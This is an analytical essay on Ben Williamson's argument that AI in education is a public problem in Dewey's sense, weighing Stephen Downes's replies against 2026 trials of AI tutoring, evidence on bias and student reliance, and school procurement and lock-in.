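# Ben Williamson's essay "AI in education is a public problem"

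## The essay and the idea of a public problem

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published the essay "AI in education is a public problem" on his blog, Code Acts in Education, in February 2024. He makes 21 short arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) in schools and concludes that AI is not inevitable, beneficial or transformative in any straightforward way, and that its use in education needs public debate and continuing oversight. The essay appeared on or shortly before 23 February, the date of a reply by Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology. Downes (2024) copied all 21 arguments and answered each in turn, so his post preserves Williamson's wording next to the objections.

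Williamson is a critical researcher of education technology. Researchers in this field ask who builds the products, who earns from them and who loses control of what, and mostly leave measuring test scores to others. Two earlier pieces led up to the essay. Williamson and Eynon (2020), in *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education*, introduced a special journal issue by tracing the subject's history through four strands: academic research, the commercial education industry, the cloud services of global technology companies, and data-driven school policy. "No one trajectory is inevitable or fixed," they wrote near the end. In 2023 Williamson made the point more sharply in a blog post, "Degenerative AI in education". Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland who publishes notes on his reading, picked out its key sentence, "Resignation to AI as an inevitable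 feature of the future of education is dangerous". Williamson was warning of lock-in, in which schools tie staff and students to technical systems that could make existing social problems worse.

"AI" in this debate covers two different things. Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of student data to predict or steer students' progress, for instance by flagging a pupil who seems likely to fail a test. Generative AI means systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or other content from patterns in their training data. Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) explain in *Time for a Pause*, a policy brief from the month after the essay, that the language model behind a chatbot turns words into numbers and calculates which word most probably comes next. AIED is the academic research field of AI in education. It grew out of the computer tutoring systems of the 1960s and 1970s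 and took shape in the 1980s, long before today's commercial products. Edtech means the digital products and services that companies sell to schools and universities.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and large promises for schools followed within months. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI revolutionise education?* lists some of the predictions, including that AI would give every student a personal tutor, end the need for the traditional school and upend what schools teach. Truthout's *Regulating AI Isn't Enough* quotes Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, telling a conference of edtech investors that AI would get to be "as good a tutor as any human ever could". According to Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* (2024), Gates in April 2023 gave the technology 18 months to fulfil his hopes. The same article recalls Thomas Edison's 1913 forecast that motion pictures would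 make schoolbooks obsolete within a decade.

Academics had made promises of this sort long before chatbots. Williamson and Eynon quote two AI researchers, Schank and Edelson, who wrote in 1989 that "AI people are in a unique position to improve education". They also quote a prediction, from a 1995 report for the research organisation RAND, that AI would "challenge and even threaten" existing teaching. After 2022, more people made such claims, and more of them had something to sell.

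### From Dewey to the classroom

The phrase "public problem" comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who worked the idea out in the 1920s. A deal between two parties is a private matter when it affects only them. Often it also affects people who had no say in it, and Dewey called these effects "indirect consequences". For example, a factory and its customers may both be content with the price of its goods while people in the town downwind breathe its smoke. When indirect consequences are serious enough that they need to be "systematically cared for", the people affected form a public, and the problem is theirs to debate and manage together.

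Mike Ananny, who teaches communication and journalism at the University of Southern California, applied this idea to generative AI in *To Reckon with Generative AI, Make It a Public Problem*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in January 2024. His examples of public problems are dirty air, polluted water, global warming and childhood education. He argues that generative AI belongs with them because it is becoming a language that people use to learn, make sense of the world and communicate. Someone who asks a chatbot for a video explaining climate change gets what Ananny calls "a statistically acceptable account of a public problem". The indirect consequence is a loss of common ground. Invented facts and botched summaries mislead the people who read them, and knowing that such errors are circulating makes everyone trust information less, including people who have never used a chatbot.

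Ananny therefore tells his readers to reject the claim of technology companies and AI "godfathers" that generative AI is a threat to human existence which only technologists can manage. "Truly public problems are never outsourced to private interests or charismatic authorities," he writes. This is wrong as a description, since England, for example, leaves its water supply to private companies. It holds up better as a norm that the public should set the terms even where a private firm does the work. In the print collection that includes his essay, the social scientist Karine Gentelet has a good answer to people who feel unqualified to question AI, which is that people understand the danger of being run over without knowing how to repair an engine.

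Williamson's own contribution is to apply the idea to schools. This is a short step, because childhood education is already on Ananny's list of public problems, so AI in schools puts one public problem inside another. He restated the argument in a November 2024 keynote to Dutch school leaders and teachers, which the National Education Policy Center, an American research centre, reposted as *Critical Keywords of AI in Education* (2024). There he asks educators to "convene around AI as a public problem in education" and to deliberate on its consequences. The link to Ananny is loose. A passage that seems to come from the essay, reposted without a byline on an NYU website, describes recent critiques of AI in education as ones that "resonate with" Ananny's call, which is a much weaker claim than that either follows from the other.

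An invented case shows how the idea works. A secondary school signs a two-year contract with an edtech company for a chatbot that tutors pupils in history. The school and the company are the only parties to the contract. The company runs the chatbot on a language model that it rents from a much larger firm, which the school never deals with.

The pupils did not sign the contract, and they cannot easily opt out. Williamson and Eynon stress that students and teachers cannot meaningfully give or withhold consent to the AI products in their schools, whereas adults elsewhere usually have at least a little choice. The teachers did not negotiate the contract either, though they will have to correct the chatbot's mistakes and fit their lessons around it. Parents have to accept whatever rules the school makes about the chatbot's use, or the absence of rules. In his keynote, Williamson mentions a US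 case in which parents took a school to court because a teacher had penalised their child for using AI on an assignment when, they said, the school had no AI policy.

The effects also extend beyond the school. The company can record how pupils use the chatbot, use those records to build the next version, and sell that version to other schools. Williamson calls the fees that schools pay economic rent, and the data that companies reuse data rent. Pupils from groups that are poorly represented in the training data may get a worse tutor than their classmates. In the keynote, he cites tests by a Stanford laboratory that found large biases in how generative AI portrays diverse student populations. Universities and employers will read grades that the chatbot influenced, and the next head teacher will inherit a system that is awkward to remove.

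The case easily meets half of Dewey's test, since many people outside the contract feel its effects. But almost any purchase by a school affects outsiders too, as Downes stresses with examples ranging from electric school buses to classroom wall maps that carry chocolate advertisements. The other half of the test is whether the effects are serious enough to need organised care. No definition can settle that, though a comparison with textbooks helps a little. In July 2023 Stefania Giannini, who heads education at UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, observed that in most countries a new textbook has to pass far more checks than a generative AI tool before it reaches a classroom. Williamson and colleagues quote her at length in their brief. Governments vet textbooks because of what they do to children who never chose them. It is hard to see why a chatbot that teaches the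 same syllabus, and answers differently each time, should need less vetting.

### What the 21 arguments have to prove

Williamson's arguments are meant to show that the effects are serious. Some concern knowledge and evidence, such as the weak proof of benefits and the risk that chatbots will spread false information. Williamson also warns against critical hype, which is criticism that accepts a seller's claims about what a technology can do and so makes those claims more credible. Other arguments concern power. AI systems are often black boxes, which users cannot inspect or explain for technical or proprietary reasons. They may also strengthen administrative progressivism, the long-standing drive to run school systems by efficiency and measurable results. The last arguments concern bias and the environmental damage caused by computing.

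Williamson writes, as quoted by Downes, that the arguments taken together "demonstrate how AI cannot be considered inevitable, beneficial or transformative in any straightforward way". He concludes from this that AI in education "requires public deliberation and ongoing oversight". The step from the arguments to the verdict on AI needs different support from the step from that verdict to the call for oversight.

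The verdict that AI in education is not straightforwardly beneficial is easy to establish. Schools could adopt a straightforwardly beneficial technology and expect good results, with no important conditions attached, so a single serious and unsolved problem is enough to support the verdict. Williamson could be wrong in many of the 21 arguments, including those about energy use and pupils' thinking, and still be right if the problem of bias is real. The number of arguments therefore matters little. Several of them also overlap, and Downes points out that the one about handing teachers' responsibility to machines largely repeats an earlier one about accountability.

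Most of the arguments, though, bear on only one of the verdict's three adjectives. Bias, loss of privacy and false information all count against "beneficial", but not against "inevitable", since a harmful thing can still be unavoidable. Against "inevitable", Williamson mainly argues that budgets, leadership and worried parents decide whether a school takes up AI, and that the companies selling it may not last. His case against "transformative" depends on his claim that AI mostly strengthens tendencies that schools already have. If readers rejected those few arguments and accepted all the others, only the part of the verdict about "beneficial" would still be supported.

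The step from serious problems to public oversight needs a further premise. Many things in schools have mixed effects without anyone calling for a public debate. Teachers use their own professional judgement to choose between two ways of introducing fractions, for example, and that seems right. Williamson's case for public deliberation depends on an idea he borrowed from Dewey and Ananny, that the problems affect people outside the deal and that the parties to it cannot be relied on to protect those people. His arguments about data, bias and control of what pupils get to know support this premise well. His argument about shaky business models supports it less well, since a school that buys from a failing company mainly hurts itself.

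This reasoning doesn't require a ban, since a public can deliberate about chatbot tutors and decide to buy them. Williamson grants in the 2024 keynote that generative AI is "undoubtedly impressive in many ways" and may turn out to have specific uses in teaching. In the month after the essay, however, he and two co-authors called for schools to pause adoption, a stronger demand than the essay's conclusion supports by itself.

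### Does anyone disagree?

Downes begins his reply by objecting that a conclusion so easy to reach may be too weak to be worth stating. He writes that "nobody is actually proposing" that AI is straightforwardly inevitable, beneficial or transformative, and adds that nobody disputes the need for deliberation and oversight. He suspects that the list is meant to "tip the scale" against using AI in education at all, a position the conclusion doesn't state.

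The predictions of 2023 suggest that some people did treat the benefit of AI in education as straightforward. Forecasts that chatbots will give every pupil a tutor as good as any human, or that schools will become unnecessary, have no important conditions attached. Williamson and colleagues cite a computer scientist with no background in education who told *The Guardian* in July 2023 that personalised AI tutoring could make traditional schools and teachers redundant. Advocates used evidence just as loosely. Williamson says in the keynote that Gates, Sal Khan of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all cited the "2 sigma" result in support of AI in schools. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom found about 40 years ago that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 98 per cent of an ordinary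 class. Bloom's tutors were human and taught a few specific subjects, and Williamson notes that nobody has ever fully replicated the effect. Anyone who applies Bloom's figure to chatbots is treating the benefit as straightforward, even if they might add qualifications when questioned.

There is less evidence that AI in schools is being presented as inevitable. Williamson and colleagues describe schools as under "tremendous pressure to accept AI as an inevitable upgrade", but that is their own summary of the mood, and a statement from someone selling AI to schools would be stronger evidence.

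Downes has the stronger case on oversight, at least judging by what people said. The same brief records that the heads of the AI companies were themselves asking for regulation in 2023. But it also reports that the large companies were trying to fend off regulation while they raced to build AI into their products, and Giannini's comparison with textbooks suggests that the general agreement on oversight had little effect in practice. People who favour oversight can still disagree about whether it has to come before schools buy AI products.

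They can also disagree about whose job it is, and Downes disagrees with at least this part of Williamson's conclusion, although his opening suggests more agreement. If a school dislikes how much money or data it must give up for AI, he advises it to "look for a different supplier", and if it worries about depending on big technology companies, he recommends running open-source software on its own hardware. These suggestions are sensible, but they are advice to a customer and do nothing for the pupil or parent who was never the customer, which is the situation Dewey's idea addresses.

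Downes also objects to the phrase itself, in a short comment on another piece by Williamson. He argues that framing AI in education as a public problem instead of something "entirely positive" sets up a false dilemma, since some AI is worrying, some is entirely good and most falls in between. This criticism would be fair if "public problem" meant "bad thing", but in Dewey's sense it means a matter that people have to manage together because its effects spread, and those effects can be good. Ananny's list of public problems, for example, includes childhood education, which he presumably supports.

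## Arguments about evidence, knowledge and students

Ten of Williamson's 21 arguments are about the claims people make for AI in schools, what pupils learn from it and which pupils lose out. The numbering here follows Downes's reply.

In argument 1, Williamson says that "artificial intelligence" is a vague term that makes most products sound more capable than they are, and that schools need to distinguish between its different kinds. Downes answers that people in the field use it as "a term of art", without claiming that any machine has achieved intelligence, and that almost every discussion starts by separating the kinds. That may be true of researchers, but it helps a head teacher less, because product labels are imprecise. In one of the trials described below, the "AI tutor" in most classes was a chatbot that simply answered questions.

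### Hype and critical hype

Argument 2 is that companies hype AI, exaggerating what it can do to win over teachers, policymakers and investors. Some critics repeat the exaggeration in their warnings, which is known as critical hype. Williamson says both kinds of hype lead schools to believe they must respond urgently to a very powerful technology, and to overlook its faults.

Downes replies that companies advertise everything and that "there's a risk of hype in everything". This doesn't answer the argument by Shi, Selwyn and colleagues, in *Toward a sociology of education and artificial intelligence*, that hype does more than mislead people. They say that talk of an AI revolution attracts investment and brings policymakers, international bodies and early users together around the assumption that AI in education is inevitable. A school may then buy a product because every other school seems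 to be buying one, even if nobody on the staff believes the advertising.

Shi and colleagues also warn fellow critics about critical hype, which they trace to Lee Vinsel's 2021 term "criti-hype". For example, someone who warns that chatbots will soon replace teachers assumes that chatbots can teach. Downes reasonably asks how common this is and who does it. Williamson names nobody in the passage Downes quotes.

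Williamson's own list is open to the charge of critical hype. In argument 11, he warns that relying on AI could weaken students' thinking. This assumes that students do rely on it, but in two of the trials below, most students barely used the AI tutor they were offered. However, the charge of critical hype can become a way to dismiss any warning about a powerful technology. Accepting a seller's claim is a mistake only if the claim is false, and some claims about what AI can do have come true since 2024.

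### Bloom's "2 sigma" and what it can support

Argument 3 is that the benefits of AI in education are unproven. Schools hear many sales pitches but see little independent evidence, and the academic studies are mostly small and set in universities. Downes replies that very little in education has proven benefits, and that people disagree about what a benefit is. He then says the important question is whether AI systems can do what their developers claim, and lists chess, translation and writing software among their successes. His first point is fair, but the second changes the subject, because a system can be very good at mathematics without making a pupil any better at it.

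Sellers often cite Bloom's "2 sigma problem" in place of evidence about chatbots. Sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Bloom called his finding a problem because no school system could afford a tutor for every child. OneTutor, a company that sells AI tutoring to universities, shows Bloom's result on its website and adds, "Generative AI now closes that gap."

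Williamson's main objection is that Bloom's tutors were human. A chatbot copies the one-to-one format of tutoring, but Bloom's result cannot show whether the format or the human tutor produced the gain.

The figure is also far too high for human tutors in general. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of tutoring in randomised evaluations at roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile rather than the 98th. A chatbot that matched human tutors would therefore have about a seventh of the claimed effect.

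AI tutors can match human tutors, at least in good conditions. For *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students, most of them aged 18 to 23, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tested them on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The students with AI tutors and human tutors made equivalent gains. But these students had accepted an invitation to take part, so the result may not hold for those who haven't chosen to, such as a 12-year-old in a remedial maths class.

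### Three trials in 2026

The most favourable of the three school and university trials is Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in June. It involved 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks leading questions and rarely gives the answer. Teachers in those classes were to use it in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. They introduced each lesson, put pupils in pairs to work with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up.

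Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than pupils in the other classes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or very large. Google was evaluating its own product, so it is reassuring that an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests. But the Gemini classes also got shared computers or tablets and a new lesson format, while the other classes carried on as usual, so the gain reflects the whole package. Google and Fab AI say much the same, calling the intervention "not a technological fix" and the teachers' part just as essential as Gemini's.

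Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial, independent of the company, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Over two school years, pupils in randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy's practice website. With one click, they could open Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints but not answers. Pupils in the other grades had the usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included other maths software.

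Pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what earlier research would predict for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. "Nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it," Oreopoulos and Low write. How pupils used the tutor in the second year may explain why. Although 96 per cent tried it at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

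The third trial produced the worst result. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. They randomly assigned half the instructors to add a chatbot to their course websites. The chatbot was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and drew on course materials. In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to it finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all the courses the difference was 0.29, with weaker evidence that it wasn't due to chance.

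In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) makes a strong objection to this finding. Only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the chatbot, and about 40 per cent of those used it for a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one. If the whole loss had come from the students who used the chatbot, they would have lost an average of about two and a half standard deviations, more than Bloom's tutors added. Liu and colleagues write that readers must consider the wider AI environment, and an official chatbot may have encouraged students to use others. With so few instructors, though, ordinary differences between them could also explain much of the gap. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, though it better supports the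 claim that students will ignore a chatbot that is simply placed on the course website.

### Unproven, and out of context

"Unproven" is now out of date as a blanket claim. Besides the Sierra Leone result, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from AI that instructors designed for their own classes. Students could not use AI on the assessments that measured this gain, which were typically supervised paper exams. In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) concludes that well-designed AI tutoring can benefit students in many ways, but she also worries about accuracy and dependence.

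But good evidence is still scarce. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, by the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), reports that a Stanford review found only 20 of 800 studies of AI in schools could show cause and effect. A school choosing a chatbot will probably find no trial of that product, and the trials above give little reason to assume that one product's results apply to another.

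This is close to argument 4, in which Williamson says people promote AI to schools as if context made no difference. He expects local conditions to decide how schools use it. Downes doubts that many people think context makes no difference. Perhaps few would say so outright, but sellers who cite Bloom rely on that belief.

The three trials differ in country, age group, product and lesson format, so they cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Students' use of the AI also differed strikingly. In Sierra Leone, where a teacher ran the session, 69 per cent of pupils reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee and Maryland, where students chose whether to use the AI, most seldom did. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes such low use as an old problem with educational software, known as the "five-percent problem" after the small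 share of students who use these products as directed.

Downes also says that argument 4 is a case against one-size-fits-all technology, not against AI, which can help teachers respond to individual pupils. Barshay's report on Goblins, a maths tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could use in 2025–26, gives him some support. Teachers chose which problems to set for which pupils, and the tutor could speak Spanish and six other languages. The half of pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Pupils were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the keener ones may simply have practised more.

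Argument 5 is that public discussion treats AI "gurus" as experts on education. Williamson says they promise higher test scores from individual automated teaching and neglect what education is for. Downes summarises this as "AI is promoted by gurus, therefore, AI is wrong", which would be a bad argument, but Williamson's complaint is about what such people leave out. Sal Khan's record partly supports it. Khan was among the most prominent people promising a personal AI tutor for every student, and Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023. He later candidly told Chalkbeat, an American education news site, that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. Yet when the Tennessee results came out, Khan wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 standard deviations was "the number I want to anchor on". He explained that it came from a secondary analysis.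 It is an estimate for pupils who took part actively for a full year, and is about twice the main result.

### What pupils get to know

In argument 7, Williamson fears that generative AI will pollute what pupils read, because it can make up facts, garble information and fail to tell good sources from bad. Downes replies that schools already have plenty of garbled information, that AI is more reliable when it works from chosen sources, and that it should be compared with human librarians and people using Google.

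Later developments support Downes on the accuracy of single answers. Models have become much more accurate since early 2024, and an AI tutor that often got its facts wrong would have struggled to match human tutors on GRE material. It is also now common to have a chatbot draw on chosen sources, as the Maryland instructors did when they selected the course materials for theirs.

Better models do less to solve another part of the problem, the amount of machine-written text. In the keynote reposted by the National Education Policy Center, Williamson mentions that Wikipedia's editors had to find and remove AI-generated material. A teacher searching for a worksheet may find such text without realizing that a machine wrote it. More accurate models could even lead people to check less. In a British survey described by Sarah (2026) in *CAISE Notes — Issue #20*, almost a quarter of children aged 9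 to 17 said they used AI to check whether information was accurate.

Argument 8 is that AI systems may become gatekeepers of knowledge, either because a personalised system selects material based on a pupil's measured progress or because an AI search tool blends many sources into one answer. Downes observes that every curriculum decision is a kind of gatekeeping. He doesn't mind a machine choosing for him, as when he puts his music player on shuffle, but he objects to companies choosing, because they act in their own interest. He and Williamson largely agree about commercial control.

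The shuffle comparison understates the problem, because a listener can skip a song but a pupil cannot ask for a topic that the system never mentioned. Public authorities, as well as companies, can use AI to restrict access to knowledge. Williamson's keynote gives the example of American schools that used AI to identify library books to ban under conservative rules against sexual content. The authorities already wanted to restrict access, and AI helped them do it faster.

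### Does reliance on AI weaken thinking?

Williamson warns in argument 11 that relying on AI could weaken students' problem solving and critical thinking, and could encourage them to treat study as a way to collect grades with the least effort. Downes replies that this harm is only something that "could" happen, that television and the grading system have already done similar damage, and that losing some abilities doesn't matter.

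The "could" was fair in February 2024, but there is now experimental evidence of harm. Oreopoulos and Low summarise a 2025 paper by Bastani and colleagues, who gave some Turkish high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students solved more practice problems, then did worse than others on an exam without AI. Students whose version gave only tutor-style guidance did not do worse. The obvious explanation is that the first group let the AI do the work they would have learned from.

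Restricting students' access to AI does not always help them learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to study for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or with the tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. Rewards for doing well in the exam may have given students a reason to use the tutor to understand the material.

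*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. Sarah reports that pupils who had to answer correctly before moving on also scored slightly better without the AI a week later.

Much larger observational studies are harder to interpret. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) covers research on 26,000 Chinese students in which users of AI homework tools had exam scores about 20 per cent lower than non-users. In the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds, according to Sarah, students who never used AI for schoolwork did better in science than those who did, even after adjustment for family background. But weaker students may turn to AI more often. Students who used AI only once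 or twice a year were among those who did worst in PISA, which suggests a selection effect of this kind, since such rare use can hardly have damaged their thinking. Weekly users who had learned to assess AI's answers critically did better than non-users.

Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than Williamson's: students learn less when AI does the exercise for them, but can learn more when it makes them do the exercise better.

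Downes's boldest reply is that most people can no longer build a fire from scratch or look after a horse, and nobody minds, because they have lighters and cars. In the same way, he says, "it may be that we no longer need problem-solving and critical thinking". This argument has some merit. The experiments all judge students by unaided exam performance, and some of what exams test will matter less as machines do it better, as schools have decided with long division.

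The comparison fails because anyone can see whether a lighter has produced a flame, but judging whether an AI's argument is sound takes some of the critical thinking that Downes is prepared to lose. Letting a skill lapse as an adult also differs from never learning it as a child. School subjects build on one another, so a pupil who skips fractions will struggle with algebra. Downes's reply works for particular techniques, but for critical thinking in general it would require people to trust machines they cannot judge, and he gives no reason why they should.

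In *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, Leaton Gray (2026) discusses England's £24 million programme to test edtech in more than 1,000 schools and colleges. She asks what happens to children's development when they no longer need to do a task themselves, and doubts that evaluating products will show this. She argues that trials lasting a term or two are too short to reveal the effects of growing up this way.

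In argument 15, Williamson says that the industry treats learning as something that happens inside one person at a screen. Downes mostly agrees, and wants decentralised systems in which people learn cooperatively while keeping their own aims. But in a later post on downes.ca, he accused Williamson of judging AI tutors by corporate rhetoric instead of by what AI was doing in education. The Sierra Leone lessons included pair work and class discussions, which shows that AI tutoring need not be solitary. They also suggest that Williamson was right to value the social side of learning, though the trial did not test pair work separately.

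### Bias

Bias, the subject of argument 20, can affect pupils in two ways, one of which is through predictions. Suppose a school district trains a system on ten years of records in which teachers seldom put children from one neighbourhood into advanced maths. The system predicts that such children will rarely succeed in advanced maths and recommends easier work for the next group. Those children then learn less, and their results are added to the records, where they seem to confirm the prediction. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the system is accurate about the past. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that biased data and modelling decisions can lead to differences in students' opportunities.

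Generated text can also be biased. A language model is trained on writing in which some groups appear rarely or mainly as stereotypes, and it can repeat that pattern when it generates a story or an example for a lesson. The Stanford researchers Williamson cites warned that the biases they found could reinforce stereotypes, erase under-represented groups and cause psychological harm.

Downes agrees with the argument ("Quite right"), but says that blaming AI is like blaming the megaphone for the Nuremberg rallies. This is an odd defence, because megaphones did help the speakers reach the crowd. A biased model can likewise spread prejudice beyond one teacher's classroom to every school that uses it. His point that developers try to reduce bias is stronger. Bias is also easier to test for in a model than in a teacher, because a school can give the model the same essay under two different names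 and compare the marks. But the test is of little use if the school cannot get the supplier to fix the bias it finds.

AI can widen gaps without any prejudice in the data. Liu and colleagues estimated that students who were the first in their families to attend university lost more than twice as much as other students, although the doubts about their main result apply here too. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger maths gained more. By this estimate, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, a quarter of the average gain. Google and Fab AI want their tools to help such pupils most, and write that this "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities".

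## Arguments about companies, teachers' work and accountability

The other eleven arguments are about the companies that supply AI to schools, the teachers who have to work with it, and who is accountable for its mistakes. Downes replies to many of them that the trouble comes from commerce or bad teaching models, not AI.

### Following one contract

Argument 12 is that AI brings private companies deeper into the systems that schools run on. Argument 13 is that schools pay these companies fees and also give them data. The invented school with the history chatbot shows how the two arguments connect.

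Suppose the school pays £12,000 a year for two years. In England, a purchase of that size usually requires three written quotes, according to *Assessment of the education technology market in England* (Bolibruchova, Hugill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Department for Education. For purchases below about £10,000, one quote and the head teacher's approval are typically enough.

The fee goes to the edtech company, which pays a model provider, such as OpenAI, according to how much text the language model processes and generates. The model provider pays a cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon, for the computers that run the model. Google is both a model provider and a cloud company. *Making Education AI-Friendly* (Williamson, 2024) describes the free ChatGPT as a marketing demo for OpenAI's paid services, which include supplying the model to other companies' products.

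Data travels the same route. The school's records system supplies names and classes so that pupils can log in. When a pupil types a question, the edtech company passes it to the model provider, whose model answers it on the cloud company's machines. The edtech company keeps a log of the exchange, from which it earns its data rent. Contracts that the school did not sign determine what the model provider and the cloud company may keep.

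After two years, the school may want to replace the chatbot. By then teachers have planned lessons around it, the pupils' histories may not transfer, and someone has to connect a new product to the records system and train the staff again. Bolibruchova and colleagues list data migration and multi-year agreements among the barriers to switching, which small suppliers create as well as large ones. One primary school in their study took 12 months to move its records to a new system. The edtech company faces a similar problem with its model provider. If the provider raises prices, the company has to pay, rebuild the chatbot on another model or charge the school more.

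Downes remembers people saying the same when schools got electricity and the internet. Schools do depend on both, and few regret it. But a school can change its electricity supplier without changing its lessons, and the supplier doesn't learn which topics each pupil struggles with. Downes accepts companies using pupils' work to improve their products if they are open about it and have consent, but he objects to them using it to sell things to pupils. That distinction is sensible, though consent means little if a pupil needs the product to do the homework.

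Schools can reduce the fees by buying together. *DfE aims to secure schools 'fair' computer software deals* (Dyson, 2026) reports that ministers plan a £360 million scheme to cut schools' software costs. The government is also drawing up an approved list of suppliers of school records systems. An official quoted in *DfE official hopes to improve ‘nightmare’ MIS procurement* (Dyson, 2026) said that companies missing from the list will not have "agreed to treat schools fairly".

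### What became of the content store

In the keynote reposted by the National Education Policy Center, Williamson uses Faculty, a London AI firm, as his example of a company doing the work of government. Faculty had run a hackathon and built a prototype marking tool for the Department for Education. Officials had found that ordinary language models didn't match national standards, so the department then hired Faculty to build a "content store", a collection of curriculum documents and teaching materials in a form that AI can process. Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, lists the contract at £3 million for one year from September 2024.

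The contract doubled in length and its price rose by a third. The Department for Education's *Content Store Contract* (2026), a notice from January, records an increase from £4.5 million to £6 million and an end date of 1 September 2026. The department explained that new priorities "necessitate the use of this contract to meet the project timelines". This is how lock-in usually works, since by the time the customer wants something more, starting again with another supplier would take too long. Two months later Accenture (2026), a consultancy with about 784,000 staff, completed its purchase of Faculty, so the department's supplier now belonged to a company that the department had not chosen.

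The store is more public than Williamson implies. By July 2026 anyone could use it, according to the Department for Education's *Advanced Support Programme* (2026). Most of its material carries a licence that allows free reuse, according to the Department's *Licensing* page, and comes from public or charitable bodies such as the school inspectorate Ofsted. The store holds no information about pupils, as a minister told Parliament in February 2026 in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pupils* (2026), although the pilot used some anonymised pupil work with parents' written permission. Data rent therefore hardly applies here, but it could if the government added more data sets to the store, as the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, wants.

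It is unclear whether the store improves teaching. Faculty's *Innovating EdTech with AI* reports that an English marking tool became 32 per cent more accurate with the store's data, but the figure comes from the company's own account of a hackathon.

Williamson also worries about what Faculty called the "codification of the curriculum", which means writing it in structures that AI tools can recognise. Selwyn (2024) makes a similar argument in *On the Limits of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Education*, using Langdon Winner's term "reverse adaptation" for people's readiness to rearrange their world to suit a technology. Reformatting a syllabus doesn't change what teachers teach, but the worry would become serious if officials began to prefer learning aims that software can mark.

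The government's AI tutoring programme is a better example of companies extracting value. According to Find Tender's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), the suppliers will own the intellectual property in any prototype tutor they create under the programme, and it "will not be widely shared".

### Would open systems avoid the problem?

Downes writes, "for the billionth time", that the problem is dependence on commercial providers. He compares opposing AI on these grounds to hating a type of mathematics because companies might put advertisements in calculators. He proposes instead that schools buy their own hardware and run open-source AI on it.

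If the invented school did this, it would pay no model provider, its pupils' questions could stay in the building, and nobody could withdraw the model or raise its price. That answers argument 12 and most of argument 13, and helps with privacy. It doesn't address standardised lessons, surrendered judgement or jobs, since a head teacher can cut staff as easily with free software as with rented software.

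Few schools could run an open model alone. Bolibruchova and colleagues report from a government survey that a fifth of English primary schools have no digital strategy, and somebody would have to keep the server secure and stop the model from giving children harmful answers. It would be more realistic for schools to share a model. The London Grid for Learning, a charitable trust owned by the city's local authorities, already provides broadband and cybersecurity to thousands of schools, and a body like that could host one. Its owners would then have to decide who pays and what the chatbot may tell young pupils. At any realistic scale, Downes's remedy therefore needs the kind of public decision that Williamson is asking for.

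### Fragile business models

In argument 14, Williamson warned that AI companies were spending more than they earned, that customers appeared to be losing interest, and that schools could be left with systems whose makers had collapsed. Downes agreed that the companies were fragile ("Oh, count on it") but thought investors' losses were for the investors to worry about. He said every buyer takes the risk that a supplier will collapse, and schools can limit it by avoiding long commitments.

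The claim about fading interest was wrong, since AI companies' revenue has grown strongly since early 2024. Costs are still a concern, because a company can sell far more and still spend more than it earns. Even without collapsing, a model provider in that position could cause trouble for a school by raising its prices or withdrawing a cheap model that the school's chatbot depends on.

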